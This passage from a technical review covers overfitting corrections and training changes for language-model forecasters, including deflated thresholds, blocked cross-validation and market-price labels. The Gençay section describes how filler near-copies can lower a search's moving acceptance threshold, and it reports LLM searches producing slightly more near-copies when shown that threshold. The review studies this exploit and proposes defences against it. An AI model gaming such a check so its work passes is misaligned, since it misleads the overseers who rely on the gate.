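Neighbouring checkpoints make nearly the same forecasts, so 96 checkpoints count as fewer than 96 independent trials. Nikolopoulos estimates the effective number of trials by dividing the square of the number of trials by the sum of all the squared correlations between them, including each trial's correlation of 1 with itself. For example, 20 trials in four unrelated families of five identical models have a sum of 4 × 25 = 100, so they count as 400 / 100 = 4 trials. Nikolopoulos finds, in theory and in simulations, that the best score from luck alone grows with the square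 root of the logarithm of this effective number.

Using a lower count of trials isn't always appropriate. If every pair of trials has the same correlation, the measured spread of their scores is already smaller as a result, so lowering the count as well would correct for the correlation twice. The effective number of trials is more suitable when the trials form families that differ from one another.

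The number of independent trials assumed can determine whether a model passes. Da Costa and Gebbie (2020), in *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading*, backtested 21,653 configurations of a neural-network trading system on South African shares. A clustering algorithm sorted them into three groups, which were counted as three trials, giving a threshold Sharpe ratio of 0.21. The best configuration passed with 0.64. Counting all 21,653 as separate trials, with the same variance, would have raised the threshold to about 1.0, and the configuration would have failed. Treating them all as independent would be far too strict, but three is a very small number for such a large search.

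### Does the winner stay near the top?

Another approach is to check whether the winner also does well on other data. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines the probability of overfitting as the chance that the trial that scores best on the data used for selection falls below the median of all trials on the remaining data.

To estimate it, they record every trial's returns over the same dates and cut the dates into an even number of equal blocks. They take half the blocks, find the trial that performs best on them, and check its rank on the other half. They repeat this for every possible choice of half the blocks, which gives 12,870 splits for 16 blocks. The estimate is the share of splits in which the best trial from the chosen half ranks below the median on the other half.

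Bailey and colleagues demonstrate the method on a rule that buys or sells on fixed days of the month. They tested 8,800 combinations of its four settings on 1,000 days of random prices. The best combination had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27, but the estimated probability of overfitting was 55 per cent, so choosing it was about as good as picking a combination at random. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best ratio was 1.54 and the probability fell to 13 per cent.

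Applying this method to forecasters takes only a table of scores from existing models, whereas the combinatorial purged method needs new training runs. Each row would be an event cluster, in date order, and each column a checkpoint or setting. All the models would be tested on events that none of them trained on.

Even twenty excellent checkpoints would have a probability of overfitting near 50 per cent if they were equally good, because their ranks would depend on chance. Bad trials lower this probability, because they pull down the median and make it easier for the winner to stay above it. Da Costa and Gebbie got 1.7 per cent for their whole search but 6.3 per cent for the 1,512 configurations in its narrower second phase. They had chosen that phase after seeing thousands of results, so a higher risk of overfitting was to be expected there. They also warn that the number of blocks can change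 the result considerably. Koshiyama and Firoozye criticised this method for its overlapping test sets.

A common shock can make the estimated probability of overfitting misleadingly low. If all the blocks share one coin toss that landed heads, the model that leans furthest towards Yes wins on both halves of the data. With enough questions, the estimate is close to zero. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for trading data that all come from the same market conditions.

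They also warn against using the measure to guide a search, because it is no longer an independent check once the search optimises for it.

### Moving the correction inside the search

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studied this problem in searches run by two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. In each search, a model proposes a trading strategy, a program backtests it, and a critic uses the result to guide the next proposal. Most searches used 453 American stocks, with data from 2017 to 2021 for the search and from 2022 to 2025 for an out-of-sample test. Others used 39 exchange-traded funds.

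Gençay's gated searches recalculate the luck threshold, √V · K(N), after every trial. They accept a strategy only if it beats both the best one so far and the current threshold. At the end, they check the winner against the final threshold and report "no certifiable discovery" if it fails.

Adding mediocre strategies can lower a threshold that moves during the search, which creates a way to cheat. Suppose a new strategy's score equals the average so far. The sum of squared deviations stays the same while the number of trials rises by one, so the standard deviation falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N). K(N) rises by a fraction of only about 1/(2N ln N). With more than e (about 2.7) trials, the fall is larger than the rise, so the threshold drops. Gençay proves this with a first-order approximation, using √(2 ln N) in place of K(N).

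The same trick would work on a set of forecasters. With 20 trials, K is 1.90, so a spread of 0.005 gives a threshold of 0.0095. If the trainer adds 20 near-copies of an average checkpoint, K rises to 2.19 but the spread falls to about 0.0035, so the threshold falls to 0.0076. A model that appears to gain 0.0085 would fail before the copies were added and pass afterwards. Saving checkpoints more often could have a similar effect, even if nobody intends it.

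Gençay proposes two defences, a minimum value for the variance, set before the search from the records of earlier searches, and a threshold that can rise but never fall. Some incentive to add filler remains, because exploring further after finding an acceptable strategy could raise the threshold. The system also rejects exact duplicates before testing them, but near-copies get through.

To test the defences, Gençay replayed 12 real search records and inserted 30 near-copies of average strategies into each. The unprotected threshold fell by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio. Setting a minimum variance reduced the median fall to 0.05, and allowing the threshold only to rise prevented any fall. With the copies added, a strategy passed the unprotected threshold in four of the 12 records, compared with one record under either defence.

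Of 37 gated searches, 36 certified no strategy, while all 16 searches without the gate reported one. In all 53 searches, the 95 per cent interval for the selected strategy's later Sharpe ratio included zero. The one certified strategy had a later Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

These results are consistent with a search that found nothing real, but they don't show that the gate made the right decisions. The intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so they could rule out only large gains. The searches also contained no strategy known to work, so nobody knows how often the gate would reject a good one. In separate searches that used company accounts, strategies with later ratios as high as 0.77 failed the gate.

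One rule stopped a search early if the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after eight or nine trials instead of about a hundred, and the intervals for their strategies' later returns overlapped those from full-length searches. A more elaborate rule penalized each trial and rewarded each certified improvement, but it never stopped a search early.

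Gençay also varied what the critic was shown. When the threshold could fall and the critic was shown it, 69 per cent of the strategies were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65 per cent when the critic was shown only raw results. When the threshold could only rise, the figure was 64 per cent. This pattern is expected from the proof, but the differences are small and each setting had only three searches with GPT-4.1.

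The hundred or so trials in a full search amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones, according to a measure based on the correlations between the strategies' returns. The formula from survey sampling gave 10 to 32 independent trials. Gençay still used the full count in the live threshold, because near-copies would lower both an effective count and the spread, which would make cheating easier. The effective count appears only in the analysis afterwards.

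### Why deflation does not improve the gradient

Gençay's searches accept or reject finished strategies without changing the language model's weights. Reinforcement learning rewards individual forecasts and updates one set of weights step by step. The trainer chooses between finished models only when comparing checkpoints.

The number of trials is also harder to define. A training run scores thousands of forecasts, but none of them is a candidate model. Bailey and colleagues advise counting only the final result of a guided search, not its intermediate steps. By that rule, a training run counts as one trial if the trainer always keeps the last checkpoint, but if the trainer keeps the best one, every checkpoint scored to choose it should count as a trial.

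A deflated score also can't simply replace the reward. As Gençay notes, a threshold that applies to all candidates affects whether the best one is accepted, but not which one is best. Similarly, subtracting 0.0095 from every rollout's reward lowers the group's mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so every advantage stays the same. In the Arland example, the optimiser would still reinforce the overconfident forecast of 0.90 most.

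A trainer could make the threshold affect training by rewarding only forecasts that pass it, but this would destroy the Brier score's useful property of giving honest forecasts the best average score. Suppose a forecast earns 1 if its Brier score is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise. When the true probability is 0.70, an honest forecast of 0.70 never earns the reward, because its Brier score is 0.09 at best. Any forecast above 0.776 earns it 70 per cent of the time, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

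The threshold still helps a trainer decide whether to release a model or continue an experiment. Rejecting a checkpoint whose lead could be luck avoids claiming an improvement that may not be real, but it doesn't remove any bias the checkpoint picked up in training.

### Trials that nobody recorded

Deflation depends on a complete record of the models tried. If a trainer ran 100 equally good models with a spread of 0.005 but recorded only the winner and a random five of the others, the correction would allow for about 0.006 of luck instead of 0.013. Recording only the best few would make the correction even smaller, because their scores lie close together and would understate the spread. Nikolopoulos points out that in modern machine learning the number of trials is often hidden in an adaptive search, where each result influences what the researcher tries next.

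The correction may also need to count other people's trials. Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether analysts who study the same data should be penalised for one another's attempts, but leave the question open. The same issue arises whenever several groups test forecasters on the same public questions. If 20 groups each publish one model, the best published score is the best of 20 trials, even if every group kept a perfect record of its own work.

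Deflation can't correct for leakage, even with a complete record of the checkpoints tried. If every checkpoint has memorized some of the outcomes, their scores all improve together and the spread between them hardly changes, so the threshold doesn't rise. Adding more leaked events makes the improvement look more significant. Bailey and colleagues say their own method takes the backtest as given and can't detect that a strategy used data from the future.

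Neither method can show how a model will perform under conditions absent from the test. Even if the trainer records every trial, a high deflated score may mean only that the model's bias suited the test period.

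## Which changes to the data and the reward reduce dependence on common shocks?

To reduce the influence of one election or one market crash on a forecaster, a trainer has to change the training questions or the reward, because purged splits and deflated scores only help evaluate the finished forecaster. Researchers have proposed many such changes and tried a few in reinforcement learning. No published experiment appears to measure whether any of them makes a forecaster less dependent on common shocks, so the arguments for most of them rely on calculation.

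### Weighting questions by event

The simplest change is to limit how much one event can influence training. If a data set has m questions about an event, the trainer gives each a weight of 1/m, so every event has the same total weight. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions about 50 events, 2,000 questions concerned a single election. With ρ at 0.3, the whole set carried as much information as about 63 independent questions. Weighting events equally raises that number to about 164.

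Equal weights go too far when the questions about an event are only loosely related. If the trainer knows ρ, the most informative choice is

weight per question = 1 / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With this weighting, the 2,000 election questions together count as much as 3.3 unrelated questions at ρ = 0.3, and as much as 95 at ρ = 0.01. The trainer should multiply the advantage by the weight, not the reward, because the original GRPO algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would cancel a weight on the reward.

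Capping the number of questions per event has a similar effect and saves computation, but it discards training questions. Ye and colleagues got better results with several forecast dates per event than with one, so it is probably better to keep the extra questions and reduce their weight.

Han and colleagues used a form of capping in reinforcement learning. Their FutureWorld system collects about 2,050 candidate questions a day and balances them across subject areas. Within each area, it groups questions with similar wording and keeps one from each group, for a total of 500. They did not train a comparison model without this step, so its effect is unknown.

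Similar wording is a poor way to identify questions whose outcomes are linked. "Will Arland's central bank cut its rate?" and "Will the finance minister resign?" have little wording in common, but both depend on the May election. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that, among pairs of generated questions on the same topic, 70 per cent were completely different and only 2 per cent quite similar. The generator therefore rarely repeated questions, but their outcomes may still have been correlated.

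Labelling events directly is feasible for thousands of questions. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) groups 4,974 questions into 4,119 clusters, each covering one event or recurring series, and uses the clusters to calculate its margins of error. Weighting would change little there because the clusters average 1.2 questions each, but it would matter more for the public training recipe *Forecasting with RL*, whose 5,232 questions cover 869 events.

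Lee and colleagues propose going further by measuring the correlations between events and choosing questions whose events are only weakly correlated, but they have not tested this. Neither weighting nor selection helps against a shock that affects every question in the period.

### Training on more periods

A shock that affects a whole period can average out only over several periods. In the coin model, each period has its own toss. If a model trains on P periods and learns the overall share of Yes answers, its expected Brier score in a new period is 0.250 + 0.028/P. The score is 0.278 after one period, 0.257 after four and 0.253 after ten. Training on four periods instead of one therefore removes three-quarters of the excess over 0.250.

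An older model can provide these periods, but its forecasts are worse and its background knowledge is more out of date. Models trained only on text up to a chosen date, such as the twelve in *DATEDGPT*, have more reliable cutoffs, but each requires pretraining from scratch. No published experiment appears to compare training on questions from one period with training on the same number of questions from several.

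Lee and colleagues also suggest training on older events that the model recalls poorly. A model may have memorised two facts without having memorised how they compare. They cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained open models on 7,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair would perform better on a benchmark. The trained system picked correctly in 77 per cent of 1,500 pairs from after its cutoff, while untrained systems did no better than chance.

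Training on comparisons may also reduce dependence on common shocks, although Lee and colleagues propose it for a different reason. A market crash lowers most share prices but has much less effect on which of two similar companies does better. Lee and colleagues say it is still unknown whether training on such comparisons improves forecasts of ordinary events.

### Are company mergers independent events?

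Another option is to train on a subject where each outcome depends mostly on its own circumstances. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) uses announced takeovers of listed companies. The system predicts whether a deal will close as announced, attract a higher bid or collapse.

The study trained its system on 1,244 deals announced from January 2022 to January 2025 and tested it on 404 deals from the following eleven months. Most deals succeed, so the study used a class-balanced Brier score, which gives good and bad outcomes for shareholders equal total weight. The system scored 0.151. The same model, GPT-4o, scored 0.201 before training, and probabilities derived from share prices scored 0.199 after recalibration.

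To derive those probabilities, Jajal and colleagues compared the target company's share price with the shares' likely value if the deal closed and if it collapsed. For example, if the shares would be worth 100 if the deal closes and 70 if it collapses, a price of 94 implies that the probability of closing is (94 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 0.80.

Training on half the deals gave a score of 0.177, which was 0.026 worse than training on all of them. If a few shared shocks had determined most of the outcomes, doubling the deals from the same years should have helped less. However, the model trained on each deal once, so halving the data also halved the training. Training twice on half the deals would separate the effect of more deals from the effect of more training.

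The study used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train the model to reproduce example reports and probabilities. Another language model wrote the reports using only facts available on the forecast date, but with hindsight about which of those facts mattered.

Jajal and colleagues state that merger outcomes are "largely idiosyncratic", but they don't report a correlation between deals. Mergers share regulators and credit markets, and one of the system's twelve research agents assesses the general climate for competition policy, interest rates and geopolitics. A new competition authority or a jump in borrowing costs could affect hundreds of pending deals. Even an average correlation of 0.01 would reduce the information in the 1,244 deals to that of about 93 independent ones.

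The failure rates in their data are the best support for their claim. Deals ended badly for shareholders 13.4 per cent of the time in the first two years, 13.6 per cent in the next and 14.4 per cent in the test period. In the two-world model with a correlation of 0.01, shocks would move the failure rate by about 3.4 percentage points either way, and these rates show no shift that large. But shocks lasting a few months could cancel out within these periods, and three periods are too few to tell us much about a rare credit crisis.

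Their error analysis is weaker evidence. A language model attributed only 3 of the system's 100 worst errors to outside shocks and 60 to missing or outdated information. The analysis covered only the main cause of each large error, so it could easily have missed a small shift that affected every deal.

A drawback of specialising is that a model trained on mergers may learn little that helps it forecast elections. The study did not test this.

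### Conditional questions and invented histories

A trainer can also remove a shock from a question by stating the shock's outcome in the prompt. Suppose the prompt says that Arland's opposition has won the election and asks whether the central bank will cut its rate. The right forecast is then 0.90, and the election no longer causes a shared error, because the model doesn't have to predict it.

However, questions about the other branch, which begin "if the government wins", never resolve, so the model gets no reward for learning that the chance of a cut would then have been 0.50. It needs that number to reach the ordinary March forecast of 0.70. If every condition in the training data came true, the model might also learn to treat any condition as a prediction.

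Lee and colleagues propose also training on outcomes that didn't happen. A trainer picks a past event and a date when its outcome was still uncertain, then has a language model write news articles in which events take a different course. The forecaster reads real articles from before that date and invented ones from after it, so remembering what really happened no longer helps. To keep the probabilities realistic, the trainer uses a model's forecast at that date to decide how often to use the real and invented outcomes.

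Lee and colleagues intend this as a remedy for memorised outcomes, but it could also be used to vary a common shock. For example, the government in Arland could win in half the training histories. The danger is that the forecaster then learns from the writer's beliefs instead of from real outcomes. If the writer makes the bank cut its rate in 80 per cent of the histories where the government wins, when the correct figure is 50 per cent, the forecaster learns that the overall probability of a cut is 85 per cent instead of 70 per cent. Nobody appears to have tested the idea on a forecaster.

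*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) notes that counterfactual questions about the real world usually can't be scored because only one history occurs. In a simulation, the tester can copy the world, change one thing and run both versions by fixed rules. In a later paper on the benchmark, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 24 models to forecast events in three simulated worlds, including rare events and the effects of deliberate interventions.

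A trainer could use the same method to rerun a shock hundreds of times and get the average over possible outcomes that a proper score requires. So far, *ForecastBench-Sim* is only a test. Models' scores on it correlated at 0.86 with general measures of their ability, but this doesn't show that training on simulated worlds would improve real forecasts.

### When is a market price a better label than the outcome?

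A trainer can reward the model for matching a prediction-market price from the as-of date instead of the outcome, because that price can't reflect a later shock. If a market prices a rate cut in Arland at 0.70 on 20 March, 0.70 stays a reasonable target whoever wins in May.

In Lee and colleagues' launch simulation, prices were better labels than outcomes when there were few similar events, but worse when there were many. Prices are much less noisy than single outcomes, but their average converges on the crowd's belief, including its mistakes.

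A common shock changes this, as the Arland example shows. Suppose the true probability is 0.70 for each of N similar questions, and prices are 0.05 too high on average with a standard deviation of 0.10. The table gives the expected squared error of each average when used to estimate 0.70.

| Similar questions | Independent outcomes | Outcomes sharing one election | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 | 0.0125 |
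| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0570 | 0.0035 |
| 80 | 0.0026 | 0.0421 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0402 | 0.0025 |

Independent outcomes become the better label after 80 questions. Outcomes that share the election never do, because their error can't fall below 0.04.

Whether a price label removes the shock depends on the date of the price. A price from June would already reflect the opposition's victory and stand near 0.90, so using it as the label for a March forecast would bring the shock back. Still, Lee and colleagues show that a price from partway between the forecast and the resolution can sometimes be the best label, particularly when the crowd misjudges an intermediate step.

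### The limits of learning from the crowd

Rewarding a model for matching market prices does not train it to forecast better than the market. Suppose the market price is 0.60 and the evidence supports 0.70. Under a squared-error reward, a model that correctly answers 0.70 receives 0.01 less reward than one that copies the price. Xu and colleagues describe the choice between training on outcomes and training on prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias, since thin trading and herding can distort prices.

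Lee and colleagues recommend using both the price and the outcome. If the label is a weighted average of the two, the best forecast is the same weighted average of the price and the share of Yes outcomes. With a weight of 0.3 on a price of 0.70, the model learns from the Arland questions to answer 0.84 after an opposition victory instead of 0.90. This reduces the shift caused by the election by 30 per cent and the resulting penalty by about half, but the model's forecast also includes 30 per cent of any error in the price.

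Jajal and colleagues used a blend of this kind for mergers. The weight on the market started at 0.3 when the deal was announced and fell to zero as the deal approached its end. They used the price from seven days after the forecast date to give investors time to absorb the news. Without the blend, the class-balanced Brier score worsened from 0.151 to 0.181. This is good evidence that blended labels can help in supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether they helped by reducing dependence on common shocks or by discouraging overconfidence generally.

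For reinforcement learning, the main evidence comes from Levy's training on prices from Polymarket's most heavily traded markets. Levy's score measures agreement with the market price, and scores closer to zero are better. Training raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from −1.66 to −0.42, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters reached about the same score, which suggests that the short news summaries in the prompts limited all three.

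In later work, the same researcher found that a model trained on prices from heavily traded markets improved quickly on those markets but generalised poorly to other types of questions. This may be because popular markets attract a lot of online commentary, so the model learns to look for other people's forecasts instead of reasoning from evidence. That doesn't work on questions few people have discussed. Training on prices can therefore remove the dependence on how events turned out but make the model depend on the crowd's forecasts.

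Putting the market price in the prompt causes a similar problem. When Afifi and colleagues showed models this price, all of the models moved their forecasts towards it and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price worsened Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075 for the leading models and by about 0.04 for the smaller trained and untrained models. Afifi and colleagues therefore trained without it.

### What does scoring against the crowd remove?

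A trainer might instead keep the outcome as the label and reward the model for beating the crowd. If the crowd's forecast is m, the reward is

(m − y)² − (p − y)²,

the crowd's Brier score minus the model's. This looks as though it should cancel bad luck, because a surprising result hurts both forecasts.

Subtracting the crowd's Brier score from the model's makes comparisons more precise. Suppose the true probability is 0.70, the model forecasts 0.70 and the crowd forecasts 0.65. The model's own score has a standard deviation of 0.183 per question, while its advantage over the crowd has a standard deviation of 0.046. If the questions are independent, measuring the advantage takes a sixteenth as many questions as measuring the model's own score with the same precision.

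Scoring forecasts relative to the crowd's doesn't change the advantages in GRPO. All the rollouts on a question share the same crowd forecast m and outcome y, so the crowd's Brier score, (m − y)², adds the same amount to each reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. For the four Arland rollouts and a crowd forecast of 0.65, the rewards after a rate cut are 0.1125, 0.0325, −0.0375 and −0.2375. Their mean is −0.0325, and subtracting it gives advantages of +0.145, +0.065, −0.005 and −0.205, the same as with the ordinary Brier score. A crowd baseline could reduce noise only in an algorithm that compares rewards across questions.

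Scoring the model relative to the crowd also does not remove the common shock from a test. For fixed forecasts, the difference between the two scores is still linear in the outcome. If the model's forecasts are above the crowd's by the same amount on a set of similar questions, the correlation between the differences is the same ρ as before, so one election can make the model beat the crowd on all of them.

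### Forecasting dates and amounts

A numerical question gives the model more information than a yes-or-no question. If Arland's bank cuts its rate by 0.25 points on 11 June, a question about the date and size of the cut distinguishes a forecast of June from one of July, and a forecast of a small cut from one of a large cut.

Mantic has tested part of this idea in reinforcement learning. In the Thinking Machines post, the model describes several scenarios for when an event might happen and gives each a weight. Software combines them into a probability curve over dates and calculates the chance that the event happens before the deadline. The reward still comes from the yes-or-no outcome. The version with these tools and research summaries gained more than the version with neither, but Mantic did not test the tools separately. Mantic was also training on numerical questions but did not report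 results.

For numerical forecasts, Xu and colleagues point to the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, so one reward covers the whole range of outcomes. A single forecast of London's temperature could then replace separate questions about whether it will fall between 37 and 38°F, between 38 and 39°F, and so on, which all depend on the same reading.

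Asking for amounts instead of yes-or-no answers doesn't protect against a wider shock, though. Suppose the errors on two amounts are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.30. If the trainer asks only whether each amount will exceed its median, the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes is (2/π) · arcsin(0.30) ≈ 0.19. Asking for the amounts therefore gives more information per question, but it also makes the shared part of the errors easier to detect and learn.

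### Rewarding consistency

Forecasts on related questions must be consistent. If a model gives a rate cut a probability of 0.70 and no rate cut a probability of 0.40, at least one is wrong, whatever the bank does. A trader could sell the model a bet on each outcome, for 0.70 and 0.40, and collect 1.10. Each bet pays 1 if it wins, and exactly one would win, so the trader would be certain to keep 0.10.

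*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency as the largest guaranteed profit of this kind. It reports substantial inconsistency in forecasts about share returns, which irrelevant details in the question could increase tenfold. The measure doesn't require outcomes, so a trainer could apply it to unresolved questions from any period. The paper discusses training for consistency only as a possible next step.

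Yuan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a small model for consistency across related questions. The model reads GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a group of these questions and revises the probabilities. Its training penalised inaccurate forecasts on the original questions, contradictions within the group and large departures from GPT-5.1's answers. On later questions, the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138, and inconsistencies fell by 82 to 90 per cent.

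Consistency alone did not produce that gain. When Yuan and colleagues adjusted the forecasts mathematically to remove every contradiction, the Brier score improved by only 2.8 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for their method. An untrained language model also removed all the contradictions, but made the score 4.0 per cent worse. Without GPT-5.1's reasoning, the trained model's improvement shrank to 2.7 per cent.

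A consistency penalty can block one kind of learned bias. A model that has learned to answer 2/3 to everything would give 2/3 both to "Will the minister stay?" and to "Will the minister leave?", and would be penalized because the two probabilities sum to more than 1. But a model that has learned to expect political change can answer 1/3 and 2/3, which is consistent and so avoids the penalty, even if the bias came from a single election.

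Lee and colleagues propose also rewarding the model for its answers to related subquestions. This could reward better reasoning, but if the subquestions depend on the same event as the main question, they give that event even more influence. A trainer would then need to count the whole group as one event.

### Waiting for the future

The surest protection against look-ahead leakage is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. A tester can fix a finished model's weights, collect its forecasts on unresolved questions and score them once the questions resolve. In FutureWorld, Han and colleagues apply the same idea during training by filling in the rewards a day after the forecasts.

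They trained three small open models this way for eight days, on 500 questions a day. The system discarded about 36 per cent of the questions because their outcomes weren't available at the scheduled time. The models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. But the models could search prediction-market sites, so they may have learned partly to find and copy the crowd's forecast.

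Live training doesn't remove common shocks. Han and colleagues tested every daily checkpoint on the same 500 questions on the same day, so one market movement that day could have affected many of the results. The eight training days were also consecutive, so a war or a market trend that lasted all week would have affected every batch. If each day had its own independent shock instead, training on all eight days would reduce the damage from learning those shocks to an eighth of what it would be after one day.

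Short horizons leave less time for a shock to arrive between the forecast and the outcome, but they give the model no practice at forecasting months ahead, where common shocks matter most. With 90-day horizons, collecting ten separate periods would take about two and a half years. The trainer would also have to either update the model on forecasts made by a much older version of it or leave its weights unchanged during each period.
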